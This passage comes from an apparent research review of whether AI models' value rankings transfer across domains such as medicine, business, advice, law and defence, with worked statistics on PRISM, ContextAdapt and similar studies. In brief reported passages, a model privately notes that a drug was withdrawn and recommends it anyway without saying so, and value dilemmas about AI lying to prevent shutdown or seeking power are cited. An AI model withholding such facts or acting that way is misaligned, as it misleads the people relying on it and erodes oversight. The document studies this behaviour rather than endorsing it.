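Five of the six predicted directions are right, but the transfer share is only about 18%, because the average loss is 0.663, compared with 0.693 for guessing and 0.528 for medicine's own scores. The direction score counts only honesty over autonomy as an error, although the prediction for safety over autonomy, which it counts as correct, is further off.

The three pairs that include autonomy account for 96% of the extra loss. On those pairs, the ranking from business and advice does worse than guessing (a loss of 0.842, against 0.693 for guessing). On the other three pairs, the transfer share is 95%. An evaluator could tell a hospital that the relative priorities of safety, honesty and efficiency carry over well, but that predicting choices that involve autonomy requires medical data.

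Advice is much easier to predict. The scores from medicine and business predict all six directions correctly. Their loss is 0.502, compared with 0.489 for advice's own scores, which gives a transfer share of about 93%. Some of this is luck, because autonomy is unusually high in medicine and unusually low in business, so the two errors largely cancel. Medicine alone would give a share of 60%, and business alone 78%.

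| Left-out domain | Directions right | Loss, other domains | Loss, own ranking | Transfer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 of 6 | 0.663 | 0.528 | 18% |
| Business | 5 of 6 | 0.598 | 0.500 | 49% |
| Advice | 6 of 6 | 0.502 | 0.489 | 93% |

The average share, 54%, is about right for business, but it would mislead anyone who planned to use the model in medicine, because it suggests that the ranking transfers moderately well everywhere. A table of shares by domain, with a further breakdown by value for the worst domains, is more useful than an average.

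A low share can also come from overconfidence, even when the order is mostly right. Halving all the gaps before predicting medicine leaves the directions the same but raises the share from 18% to 43%. The same change would lower the share for advice from 93% to 67%. The evaluator has to choose any such adjustment without looking at the left-out domain, and so can't tailor it to that domain.

### Random splits and shared stories

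A more common check holds out a random selection of scenarios, or of item pairs as Chawla and colleagues did, and fits the ranking on the rest. With three domains of equal size, about a third of the remaining scenarios would still be medical, so the fitted scores would be close to the global scores. They would predict the held-out medical choices with a loss of 0.589, an apparent transfer share of 63%, but the true share for a model never tested in medicine is 18%.

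*Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) considers a random split appropriate if the new cases will come from groups already in the training data, and recommends holding out whole groups if they won't. A company that will only use the model for medicine, business and advice, and has data on all three, doesn't need to leave a domain out. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) similarly recommends that biomedical researchers decide what will be new when the model is in use before choosing the split. It also warns that repeating a split at the wrong level doesn't correct the problem. Fifty random splits would give a more precise estimate of the 63%, but they wouldn't measure how well choices can be predicted in a new domain.

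Matched scenarios use the same stories in several domains, so a left-out domain still shares stories with the domains used for the fit. A Bradley–Terry model with four values can't fit each story separately, but its estimates can include the stories' average lean towards one value. Suppose five stories test safety against autonomy, and their leans vary with a standard deviation of 1.25 in log-odds. Their average lean will typically be about 0.56 in one direction or the other. If the same five stories appear in every domain, they will shift the gap between safety and autonomy by the same amount everywhere. The ranking will predict that shift correctly in the left-out domain, even though it comes from the stories and not from the AI model's priorities.

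The evaluator can avoid this problem by holding out stories as well as domains. With five matched stories per pair, the evaluator could fit one ranking to the first three stories in the other domains, and the other ranking to the same three stories in the left-out domain. The evaluator would then use each ranking to predict the model's choices in the last two stories in the left-out domain. Comparing the result with that of a test that reuses all five stories would show how much of the apparent transfer came from the shared stories.

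This problem affects existing datasets too. Chiu and colleagues started from 1,040 short questions, such as whether an AI system would lie to prevent another from being shut off, and expanded each into ten dilemmas in different contexts. Their final set of 3,000 dilemmas averages about three per question. If an evaluator left out all the healthcare dilemmas, many of the questions behind them would still appear in dilemmas about education or science.

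Decisions about the analysis can also leak information from the left-out domain, for example when evaluators merge similar values, remove odd scenarios or choose how many orderings to fit after looking at all the data. To keep the test fair, they have to make these decisions without looking at data from that domain.

### How precise the transfer share is

When there is little data, estimation error in the domain's own ranking makes the transfer share too high. For a ranking of four values fitted on $n$ independent choices, this error adds roughly $3/(2n)$ to the expected log loss, because the ranking has three free scores. With 60 choices, that is 0.025, which would raise the loss of advice's own ranking from 0.489 to 0.514 and the transfer share to about 106%. The share would exceed 100% because 60 choices are too few, not because the other domains describe the model's priorities in advice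 better than advice does.

The same formula shows when new data are worth collecting. If the scores from the other domains had no error, the evaluator would need about 110 choices from the advice domain before a ranking fitted to those choices alone predicted as well as the transferred one. In the medical domain, about a dozen would be enough, although the approximation is rough for samples that small.

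The small number of domains is a bigger limitation. *Model validation in machine learning* notes that results from leaving out one hospital or laboratory at a time are very uncertain when there are few hospitals or laboratories. Even with seven domains, if domains are like random draws from a larger population, the next one has roughly a one-in-eight chance of having a lower share than all seven.

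In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) use a similar assumption to calculate a range for the error in a new domain. They tested how well models fitted on one group of people predict how another group values lotteries. Two flexible machine-learning methods slightly outperformed two standard economic theories in most cases within a group, but the economic theories were more reliable across groups. They divided each model's error in the new group by the lowest error that any of the models could achieve there. The 5th and 95th percentiles of this ratio were 1.02 and 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory, a standard theory of risky choice, and 1.02 and 6.42 for a random forest, one of the flexible methods.

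When Andrews and colleagues used only groups that had seen the same lotteries, the difference almost disappeared. The flexible methods therefore seem to have had more trouble with unfamiliar lotteries than with unfamiliar people. If value rankings behave similarly, a transfer test with matched scenarios could give a more optimistic result than one in which the new domain has its own typical conflicts. The result is also a reason to compare simple and complex value models on left-out domains, because a mixture of orderings that predicts hidden pairs better could still transfer worse.

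A single ranking can be a useful starting point even when domains vary. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) fitted Bradley–Terry rankings of recommendation algorithms on 79 datasets and predicted which would do best on ten others. The Bradley–Terry methods identified the best algorithm only 24% to 28% of the time, but their predicted top five included about 3.3 of the actual top five on average. Using dataset features made the rankings more accurate overall, though the simple ranking was a strong baseline. With enough domains, evaluators of AI values could try using domain features, such as stakes, in the same way.

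### The nearest tests so far

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have fitted a value ranking on some subject domains and used it to predict an AI model's choices in another. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) studied how 12 language models apply honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. It left out one domain at a time to check that no single domain was responsible for its averages, but didn't predict choices in the omitted domain.

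The closest test uses games instead of subject areas. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had three language models play three games in which a player's own earnings can conflict with another player's earnings, equality or the environment. Players contribute to a shared fund in one game, have to contribute enough to avoid a collective loss in another, and draw on a resource that can run out in the third. The researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to each outcome, along with habits such as short-sighted planning or repeating the previous move. They then used the estimates from one game to predict choices in the other two without refitting.

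The predictions were usually at least as accurate as those of a benchmark based on the priorities in the model's instructions and the assumption that the model would pursue them perfectly. They also had a lower log loss in every comparison. Abels and colleagues explain that the log-loss advantage is large mostly because the benchmark is overconfident, giving almost no probability to any choice except the one that best serves those priorities. A comparison with guessing would have been more informative. The game about avoiding a collective loss gave the best predictions for both other games, so transfer may depend on which domains are in the fit as well as on how many.

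This evidence is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well a model's own priorities transfer. The results average over 23 personas, and each persona's instructions about what to care about were in the prompt for every game, so some of the transfer reflects a model following the same instructions twice. Even so, the instructions' effect varied between games. When a persona cared only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment averaged 0.88 in the shared-fund game and 0.99 in the collective-loss game, but 0.42 in the resource game.

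La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, left out domains in a study of models' activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. They told eight small open-weight models to act as a person with a particular past, then gave them an unrelated decision, such as how much of an accidental €30 credit to return. They then computed a *direction*, the average difference between activations after a morally good past and after a neutral one. Adding this direction to a model's activations should make the moral option more likely, and subtracting it should make it less likely.

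The decisions came from four domains: care, fairness, honesty and responsibility. La Cava and Tagarelli estimated the direction from three of them and tested it on the fourth. When they pooled the results for all four, the direction worked both ways in seven of the eight models, though its strength depended on which domain was left out. The left-out domain wasn't completely new, because they had used data from all four to choose where in the model to intervene. The domains are also kinds of moral issue, not subject areas. The test shows that an intervention transfers between them, but it doesn't show whether a ranking of values does.

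A second test in the same study suggests that a held-out part of one's own benchmark is a fairly easy test to pass. When La Cava and Tagarelli applied the directions to 200 decisions from Moral Stories, a separate dataset written by people, the probabilities moved as intended both ways in only five of the eight models. In the smallest model, they moved the wrong way both times. The original decisions all offered three options ordered by how much the person gave up, and this shared format may have helped the directions transfer between domains.

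Chiu and colleagues developed LitmusValues to rank 16 values. Before looking beyond the method's own dilemmas, they related the values to seven risky behaviours within them. For example, actions associated with truthfulness were 0.22 times as likely to involve power-seeking as other actions, while actions associated with creativity were 2.89 times as likely. These figures don't test a prediction about new choices. A language model labelled both the values and the risky behaviours of the same actions, so part of the relationship may come from the labelling.

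Chiu and colleagues then compared the value scores of 28 AI models with their results on HarmBench, which tests whether models resist harmful requests, such as requests for help with cybercrime. Models that gave privacy a higher priority tended to be safer (rank correlation 0.51), as did those that favoured truthfulness (0.43). Models that favoured care (−0.48) or sustainability (−0.55) tended to be less safe. Six of the 16 values had statistically significant correlations. With a strict correction for testing 16 values, a correlation would need to be at least roughly 0.54 in either direction to be significant, and only sustainability would pass. Many of the 28 models are also related, which weakens the evidence further.

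HarmBench goes beyond the original dilemmas because it covers deliberate misuse. But the analysis can only suggest which AI models are riskier, not predict how one model will choose in an unfamiliar domain. The correlations were also calculated after the fact, on the same models. A stricter test would use some of the models to decide how to weight the values, then predict the HarmBench scores of the rest.

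The study came closer to comparing domains when it calculated separate rankings for its five most common contexts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between these rankings was 0.76 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.69 for GPT-4o. This makes fairly good transfer plausible, though related dilemmas in different contexts may have raised the agreement, and similar rankings don't guarantee accurate probabilities.

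A researcher who signs as Tim published exploratory Bradley–Terry rankings on the forum LessWrong, based on 43,960 questions that each set two of 3,302 values against each other. The fit included a term for questions worded to favour one value. Across 50 random splits, rankings fitted to 90% of the questions predicted which value a model favoured in the rest, with accuracy ranging from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok-4. Because the splits were random, these figures don't show how well the rankings would predict choices in a new domain. They also measure only which value a model favoured, not how strongly.

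Tim also tested whether the rankings hold in longer conversations, using an automated tool that questions a model over many turns and grades the values in its answers. For 20 pairs of values, the rankings predicted the stronger value more often than chance. This was a favourable test, because it used pairs with large predicted differences and the four models whose choices were most predictable. In a harder test, rewording borderline requests to appeal to a model's highest-ranked values didn't make the models refuse less often overall.

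Researchers could run the missing test on existing data. Lee's PRISM benchmark covers every value pair in seven domains, so researchers could leave out each domain in turn. However, each model wrote its own scenarios. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) calculated how often language models favour each of four values, overall and within individual Reddit communities. Leaving out one community at a time would need no new model responses.

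## What studies across subject domains have found

Several studies have compared AI models' choices across subject areas, but none of them applied all of these tests to a value ranking. Two of them provide enough data for a rough estimate of the global share.

### Seven professions in PRISM

Lee's PRISM benchmark is the broadest of these studies. In each of its seven professional domains, every pair of values appears at three levels of severity and with three kinds of deadline. The AI model writes five stories for each combination, so every value appears in 405 scenarios per domain. In March and April 2026, Lee ran the benchmark on eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Mimo V2 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash Lite, GPT-5 Nano, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 35B. Most of these are smaller or cheaper models, so the results may not apply to their developers' best models.

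Universalism ranked first overall for four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Security ranked first for the other four, including GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast. Power ranked last in every domain for Claude Haiku 4.5 but fifth of ten overall for Grok 4.1 Fast.

These are the main changes between domains that Lee describes:

| Domain | Change |
|---|---|
| Defence | Security wins 95.1% to 99.8% of its scenarios in six of the eight models |
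| Healthcare | Hedonism gains 21.2 percentage points and self-direction 8.5, while security loses 9.3 |
| Law | Security and conformity gain |
| Education | Benevolence and self-direction gain |
| Business | Achievement makes its largest gain |
| Counselling | Benevolence and hedonism gain, and power loses |
| Technology | Security and universalism dominate, and tradition loses |

The defence result is extreme. A win rate of 99.8% means that security lost about one scenario out of 405.

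Most of these changes fit the professions. Hospitals care about patients' choices and comfort, for example, and in PRISM "hedonism" can mean a patient's quality of life. But the same word can stand for different things in different domains. PRISM's options name their values, and "security" probably means protecting a country in a defence dilemma but more likely means one person's safety in counselling. A model that gives more weight to national security than to personal safety would then seem to change its priorities between the two domains, even though the weight it gives each kind of security stays the same.

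The win rates within a domain also depend on each other. Every scenario has one winner and one loser, so the ten win rates have to average 50%. If security rises from 78% to 98%, the other nine values must fall by 2.2 points on average, even if the model's preferences among those nine stay the same. The three healthcare shifts in the table total a gain of 20.4 points, so the other seven values must have fallen by 20.4 points in total.

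Lee also counts which value comes first in each domain. Six of the eight models put universalism first in healthcare and counselling, but only four did in business and technology. In education, Grok put self-direction first (91.9%) and Gemini put benevolence first (85.4%). These counts can make small changes look large, because a small shift can change which value comes first when a model ranks two values almost equally. Choices between security and universalism were among the least consistent when the story changed, which suggests that many models rank those two almost equally.

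(Lee explains the inconsistency by saying that security and universalism are neighbours in Schwartz's theory. They aren't neighbours in the usual version of it, and their similar scores are a simpler explanation.)

All eight models also favoured security more when the decision was urgent than when it concerned the long term, by 2.6 to 21.4 points. PRISM uses the same deadlines in every domain, so they can't explain its domain effects. But deadlines could explain differences between domains in an ordinary collection of dilemmas, where medical cases are more often emergencies.

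### A global share for Claude Haiku 4.5

In Lee's tables for Claude Haiku 4.5, the ten values' win rates in healthcare and defence have a correlation of 0.75 and a rank correlation of 0.71.

The same tables give a rough global share, the fraction of the variance in value scores that belongs to the global ordering. Suppose that each domain's win rates consist of a global part and an unrelated domain part. Only the global part makes the two domains vary together, so their covariance estimates its variance:

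$$\text{global share} \approx \frac{\text{Cov}(x_{\text{health}},\, x_{\text{defence}})}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{Var}(x_{\text{health}}) + \text{Var}(x_{\text{defence}})\right]} \approx 0.74$$

This is almost the same as the correlation because the win rates are about equally spread out in the two domains.

The calculation counts noise as a domain effect, but there shouldn't be much noise with 405 scenarios per value. Even if the five stories in a set gave no more information than one, removing the noise would probably raise the share by only about four points.

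The choice of domains matters more. Defence had the most dramatic shifts in the study, so comparing healthcare with counselling might well give a higher global share. The correlation also rests on only ten values. If we treat them as a sample from a larger set, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.94. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote both the healthcare and defence stories itself, so the 26% that isn't global includes any difference in how it writes about the two subjects.

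### Why the overall ranking is a poor yardstick

Comparing each domain with the overall ranking, instead of with another domain, makes the domains look more alike than they are. One reason is that the overall ranking includes the domain being compared. The other is that averaging over seven domains cancels out much of what is specific to the others.

If every pair of domains correlates at $r$ and the scores are equally spread out in all $D$ domains, a single domain's correlation with the overall average is

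$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (D-1)\,r}{D}}$$

The table shows the effect with seven domains.

| Comparison | Unrelated domains | Domains that correlate at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| One domain with another | 0 | 0.75 |
| One domain with the average of the other six | 0 | 0.84 |
| One domain with the average of all seven | 0.38 | 0.89 |

Even a model with no global ordering would show a correlation of 0.38 between its ranking in each domain and its overall ranking. To estimate how well a ranking carries over to a new domain, an evaluator should use the first row if the ranking comes from one domain and the second row if it comes from several.

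Shifts have the same problem on a smaller scale. If security's win rate in healthcare is 9.3 points below its overall rate, it is 10.9 points below its average in the other six domains.

### How stable the PRISM choices are

Lee reports that for all eight models, at least three of the five stories in every set led to the same choice. This is not evidence of stability, because at least three of any five choices between two options must agree, and a model choosing at random would also score 100%.

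The proportion of sets in which all five stories led to the same choice is more informative. It ranged from 57.4% to 69.2% across the models, compared with about 6% for coin tosses. When Lee gave the models identical prompts again, they changed their answers only 1.4% to 8.3% of the time. Even at the highest of these rates, all five choices would match about 80% of the time, so the stories themselves probably caused most of the disagreement. Lee repeated the prompts in only four of the seven domains.

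PRISM also needs independent replication. Lee founded and runs the AI Integrity Organization, the Geneva non-profit behind the benchmark, which invites organisations to contact it about evaluating particular models. The non-profit hasn't published the scenario texts or the scoring algorithms, so outsiders can't check whether autonomy is as much at stake in a typical defence scenario as in a typical business one, which is the main thing they would need to know before treating the domain shifts as changes in priorities.

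### Advice on Reddit

*Growth First, Care Second?* uses dilemmas written by real people, which avoids the problem of models writing their own. Its domains are four Reddit communities, which cover women's advice (3,095 posts), careers (1,760), friendship (484) and men's advice (389). GPT-4o named the main value behind each of the two options in all 5,728 dilemmas. The researchers then grouped the 2,288 labels into four broad values: growth, achievement, security and connection. Two of them checked 800 of GPT-4o's labels and both accepted 92%.

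GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose an option in each dilemma without explaining why. Reversing the order of the options left 92.5% of the choices unchanged.

The study measures each value's *winning rate*, the average of its win rates against the other three values. It reports the differences between these rates in every community, and because the four rates have to average 50%, we can work out the rates themselves. For GPT-4o they are:

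| Value | Women's advice | Careers | Friendship | Men's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 52% | 60% | 68% | 56% |
| Achievement | 50% | 52% | 58% | 52% |
| Security | 52% | 46% | 40% | 52% |
| Connection | 46% | 42% | 34% | 40% |

Connection ranked last in every column, as it did for the other two models. Growth ranked above it in all 12 combinations of model and community, and the difference was statistically significant in 11. The top of the ranking was less stable. For Gemini, growth came first in careers and men's advice, security in women's advice, and achievement in friendship, though often by tiny margins.

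Applying the calculation from the four-value example to these rates gives a global share of about 59% for GPT-4o, 70% for DeepSeek and 77% for Gemini. The true shares could be quite a bit higher, because these figures also count noise as a domain effect, and there is a lot of noise here. The friendship community accounts for about half of the variation between communities, but it has only 484 posts, and some of its value pairs are probably rare. These shares can't be compared with the 74% from PRISM, because the two studies use different sets of values.

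The researchers highlight one change between communities. For all three models, security's winning rate was 5.8 to 9.2 points higher in women's advice than in careers, and growth's was 7.5 to 10.2 points lower. All six differences are significant at the 5% level (p = 0.004 to 0.04).

However, the study made 72 comparisons of this kind and reports no correction for multiple comparisons. Twelve were significant, while chance alone would produce three or four if the communities didn't differ. So some of the differences are probably real, but it is hard to say which. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.0007, which none of the six reaches. The agreement among all three models adds only a little evidence, because they answered the same posts with the same value labels. The rise in security and the fall in growth aren't independent either, since the rates have to average 50%.

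One overlooked difference has stronger statistical support. For all three models, connection had a lower winning rate in friendship advice than in women's advice, by 11 to 14 points, and DeepSeek's p-value is below 0.001. The likely reason is that people who ask strangers about a friendship often have a bad one, so the option that preserves the connection may be worse.

### Whether the mix of conflicts explains the shifts

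Women's advice and career advice involve different conflicts, so the mix of conflicts could explain why security and growth fare differently in the two. The winning rate rules out the simplest version of this explanation because it gives a value's three opponents equal weight, so a community with more conflicts between security and growth doesn't automatically get different rates.

But each broad value covers many narrower ones, and the mix of narrower values still matters. The most common conflict was stability against growth in career advice, and security against respect in women's advice. Both stability and security fall under "security" in the broad grouping.

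If a model chooses personal safety over growth 70% of the time and a stable job over growth 40% of the time in every community, its overall rate of choosing security over growth can still vary between communities. For example, personal safety might be at stake in 60% of the security–growth dilemmas in women's advice but only 10% of those in careers, with a stable job at stake in the rest. The model would then choose security 58% of the time in women's advice and 43% in careers. That 15-point gap is larger than any of the six differences the researchers found, even though the model's priorities are the same in both communities. Comparing the same narrow conflict in both communities would show whether the model's priorities differ, and the researchers have released the data needed to try this.

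The preference for growth over connection could also come from a general preference for change. In one of the study's examples, a woman is deciding whether to move to a city, which GPT-4o labelled fulfilment, or stay in a small town, which it labelled stability. If growth usually means making a change and connection usually means staying put, a preference for change could produce the same result in every community, much like the preference for inaction discussed earlier.

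### Relationships and ethics as a separate cluster

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, also used Reddit posts, but controlled the mix of values better. They took 600 posts from each of five categories: careers, finance, education, relationships and ethics. For every post, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 each wrote one possible action for each of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers divided these 20 actions into five four-option questions, so every value was available equally often in every category.

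Ten AI models, five American and five Chinese, took the test. Nine answered all 15,000 questions, and Grok 4, which was slower and more expensive to run, answered a random tenth of them. Averaged over the categories, their value profiles were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair of models.

Huang and colleagues then calculated a separate profile for each model in each category, which gave 50 profiles, and used *principal component analysis* to plot them in two dimensions. The profiles formed two tight clusters, one with all the relationship and ethics profiles and the other with all the career, finance and education profiles. In this dataset, the category was therefore more informative about a profile than the model was.

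The plot can't show how large this domain effect is, because principal component analysis normally subtracts the average profile before looking for differences. A global ordering that all 50 profiles share therefore disappears from the plot, as it does in factor analysis. The two clusters could rank the values in the same order, with slightly different spacing between the values. Huang and colleagues describe the models' preferences as convergent across the five categories, which is compatible with two clusters if the distance between the clusters is small.

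The options may also differ in quality. In one question, a parent is upset that a former partner plans to introduce their three-year-old to a new girlfriend without discussing it first. One option is to propose a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed, and another is to remind the former partner of the family's traditions. Most advisers would prefer the first, whatever they think of tradition. If actions based on tradition sound sensible in some categories and forced in others, every model's profile will shift between categories in the same way. This would also help explain why the models agreed closely with each other and with the average of 47 human participants (r = 0.99).

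The near-perfect agreement in *Knowing But Not Doing* contrasts with PRISM, where the models split evenly over which value comes first. The two studies differ in many ways, but some of the disagreement in PRISM may come from how the models write, because each model wrote its own stories, while all the models in *Knowing But Not Doing* answered questions from one shared set.

Huang and colleagues have published their raw results, so other researchers could calculate a global share for each of the ten models. A small change extends the Bradley–Terry model to four options by making the probability of choosing option $i$ proportional to $e^{u_i}$.

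### A closer look at medicine

Chandak and colleagues studied only medicine, but their results show how uncertain a ranking can be even within one domain. They gave 50 clinical dilemmas to 12 AI models, ten times each, and to 25 physicians. In the typical case, 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times, even though the physicians often disagreed with one another.

This consistency didn't make the rankings reliable. When Chandak and colleagues refitted them using the same choices but tags from a second group of physicians, only two of the 12 models kept the same order of all four values, and only six kept the same top value. Because re-tagging a single domain changed the top value for half of the models, a difference of that size between medicine and business wouldn't by itself show a domain effect.

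Comparisons with the physicians were more stable. The models closest to the physicians under the original tags were mostly still the closest under the new ones. Four models (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) stood out for giving autonomy only 6.1% to 12.8% of the total weight, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group.

Those percentages make a meaningful difference look much larger than it is, because of how Chandak and colleagues convert fitted weights into shares. If the values other than autonomy have equal weights, the 43.7% corresponds to choosing an option that promotes only autonomy over one that promotes only justice about 56% of the time, and the 6.1% corresponds to choosing it about 39% of the time.

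The low weight on autonomy is compatible with PRISM's finding that self-direction gained priority in healthcare, because PRISM compares healthcare with other domains, while Chandak and colleagues compare models with doctors. A model can give more weight to a patient's wishes than to an employee's and still give them less weight than a doctor would. Chandak and colleagues didn't measure how priorities vary with clinical context. Their 50 cases range from organ transplants to psychiatry, so a single medical ranking could conceal differences within medicine.

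### Whose instructions count in medicine and law

*To Whom Do Language Models Align?* directly compares law and medicine, although it ranks people and institutions instead of values. Across 7,136 scenarios, ten AI models faced conflicting demands from users, institutional authorities and professional standards. For example, a hospital administrator might tell a medical AI to cut costs in a way that goes against the clinical evidence.

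Whether the models gave more weight to the user or to the authority depended on the domain, medical or legal, and the pattern varied between model families. The weighting also changed with the type of request, even when the content was identical. A company that tested a model only in medicine could be wrong about whether it would favor the user or the authority in a legal dispute.

The result may not reflect a change in how much the models respect authority in general. A hospital administrator and an authority in a legal case have different powers, and a model may have good reasons to defer to one more than the other. Ranking the parties also reveals little about why a model sides with one over another. In one case, a model noted in its private reasoning that a drug had been withdrawn from the market, then recommended it anyway under pressure from an authority, without mentioning the withdrawal.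 That choice could count as putting obedience above honesty or above safety, and the ranking of the parties would be the same either way.

### Stakes and professional rules

None of these studies shows whether a model's choices change because of the subject area itself or because of something that comes with it. The best evidence on this question is from ContextAdapt, a benchmark by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi. It tests one value at a time in four professional domains, using scenarios built from shared templates where possible. A panel of three AI judges scored whether 12 models recommended what professional rules require.

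The models did so 95.9% of the time on average, with little variation between domains. The gap between the best and worst domains was 1.1 points for honesty, 4.6 for autonomy and 7.3 for confidentiality.

A second experiment varied the details of selected scenarios while keeping the correct answer the same. Naming the profession made almost no difference (89.1% when named, 88.1% when not). This suggests that words like "doctor" or "lawyer" don't drive domain effects, but subject area could still matter, because the models may have recognised the profession from the facts.

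Stakes had a much larger effect. The models followed the rules in 93.7% of high-stakes scenarios and 83.4% of low-stakes ones. The gap was 9 to 12 points whichever of the three judges was used, but it varied widely across the 144 combinations of model, domain and value, exceeding 20 points in 43 of them.

In medicine, higher stakes seemed to make models more willing to disclose information. Llama 3.1 70B met the duty of honesty every time when the omitted information had serious consequences, but only 8.8% of the time when the consequences were minor. The confidentiality rules required silence, and ten of the 12 models followed them less often when the stakes were high, with Gemma 3 27B falling from 92.5% to 30.0%. An evaluator who pitted honesty against confidentiality in high-stakes medical cases and low-stakes business cases could therefore easily find that models rank the two values differently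 in each domain, and wrongly attribute the difference to the domain rather than the stakes.

ContextAdapt also shows why a global share of 100% isn't always desirable. Doctors may withhold information from a patient in rare cases where disclosing it would cause serious harm. A lawyer must not mislead the court, even when honesty works against the client. A model that follows both sets of rules will treat honesty differently in the two professions, and a fitted ranking may record this as a domain deviation. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi use the term *calibrated contextual adaptation* for the ability to adapt only when the rules change. Their test is limited because no doctor, lawyer or other professional checked their reading of the rules, and because the three judges were among the 12 models tested.

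The table compares what each study offers for the three main tests.

| Study | Measurement invariance | Global share | Held-out-domain prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Outsiders can't test it without the scenario texts | About 74% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from two domains | Not reported, though the design covers every value pair in seven domains |
| *Growth First, Care Second?* | Can't separate changed priorities from different dilemmas | About 59% to 77%, with noise counted as a domain effect | Not reported, but possible with the released choices |
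| Huang and colleagues | Balances the values, but the quality of the options may vary by category | Not reported, but possible with the released results | Not reported, but possible with the released results |
| Chandak and colleagues | Covers one domain, where new tags changed most rankings | Needs at least one more domain | Could supply a medical ranking to test elsewhere |
| *To Whom Do Language Models Align?* | Can't separate respect for authority from the kind of authority | Doesn't rank values | Suggests that the order of user and authority transfers poorly between medicine and law |
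| Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi | Uses the best-matched scenarios, but tests one value at a time | Doesn't rank values | Not tested |

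## How much the task and the form of the question change the ranking

Suppose an evaluator tests an AI model on medicine with multiple-choice questions and on business by having it draft memos. If the two value rankings differ, the cause could be the subject area, the job the model was doing or the way it had to answer. A *task framing* is the job the model is doing while it chooses, such as writing a news article, and it can change while the subject area stays the same. So can the form of the question, since a model may have to rate a value, pick one of two options or write a free answer.

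### The same choices in five task framings

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether AI models keep the same preferences when only the task framing changes. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 4 and Qwen3 30B. Each model chose between two options, either with no task (the neutral framing) or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. A line before the question named the task, and a line after the options instructed the model to reason within that task before answering. Every pair of options appeared in both orders, and the two experiments produced over 1.2 million choices.

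In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes, and two were largely factual, such as which has a higher life expectancy. The researchers compared each model's choices on each question between every pair of framings. The choices differed significantly in 37% of these 300 comparisons (40% for taste questions and 31% for factual ones).

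Earlier research found that ChatGPT favours countries in the Global North. On the taste questions, the difference in average rank between northern and southern countries varied by 1.9 places out of 15, depending on the framing. Compared with their own averages, all five models leaned further towards the South in the vlog framing and further towards the North in the neutral one.

The second experiment used 50 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, which found that one ordering was enough to fit a model's choices. The outcomes fell into six categories: human life, money, animals, the powers of AI systems, the model's own survival, and world events. The researchers fitted Thurstonian scores separately for each framing.

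The rankings from two framings had an average correlation of 0.96. Yet in the average model, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of framings. That percentage makes the rankings look less stable than they are, because each outcome had ten chances to change, one for each pair of the five framings. Of the individual comparisons, 21.9% were significant, and outcomes moved by an average of 2.5 places out of 50.

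Some of the changes matter, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions when the question was framed as a school essay. It did so for two regions in the vlog framing and for none in the other three framings.

### How a high correlation can hide a changed order

The correlation is 0.96 despite so many changes in rank because the categories are far apart. Most models prefer saving a life to receiving money, and receiving money to going into debt, in any framing. A hypothetical example with nine outcomes shows how much these gaps raise the correlation.

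| Outcome | Rank in framing A | Rank in framing B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a death in Europe | 1 | 3 |
| Prevent a death in South Asia | 2 | 2 |
| Prevent a death in Latin America | 3 | 1 |
| Save 100 dogs | 4 | 6 |
| Save 100 elephants | 5 | 5 |
| Save 100 dolphins | 6 | 4 |
| Internet fails for a week | 7 | 9 |
| House prices crash | 8 | 8 |
| Nuclear war breaks out | 9 | 7 |

The order within every category is completely reversed, which is a correlation of −1. The overall rank correlation is

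$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 24}{9 \times 80} = 0.80$$

where $d$ is the difference between an outcome's two ranks and $n$ is the number of outcomes. With six categories of eight outcomes each, reversing every category would still leave an overall correlation of about 0.95. If the order within each category were random, the expected figure would be 0.97. The real categories overlap more than these do, but an overall correlation of 0.96 clearly says little about the order within them.

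Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, compared two devices that measure how fast people can breathe out. The readings correlated at 0.94 over the full range, but at 0.88 among people below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 among those above. Yet the two devices could differ by almost 80 litres per minute for the same person, too much for clinical use. Bland and Altman recommend looking at the size of the differences instead of the correlation.

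A low correlation within a category can also mislead. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Correlation in restricted ranges of data*, show that correlations shrink whenever researchers restrict the range, even if the underlying relationship is the same everywhere. The category for the model's own survival has only four outcomes, so moving one by two places lowers the correlation to 0.40, the lowest figure for Mistral Small 4 in this category. The human life category has just two outcomes, an averted death and an extra year of healthy life, each repeated for seven regions. A model that values people equally everywhere would value each outcome almost equally across regions, so small shifts could reorder the regional versions.

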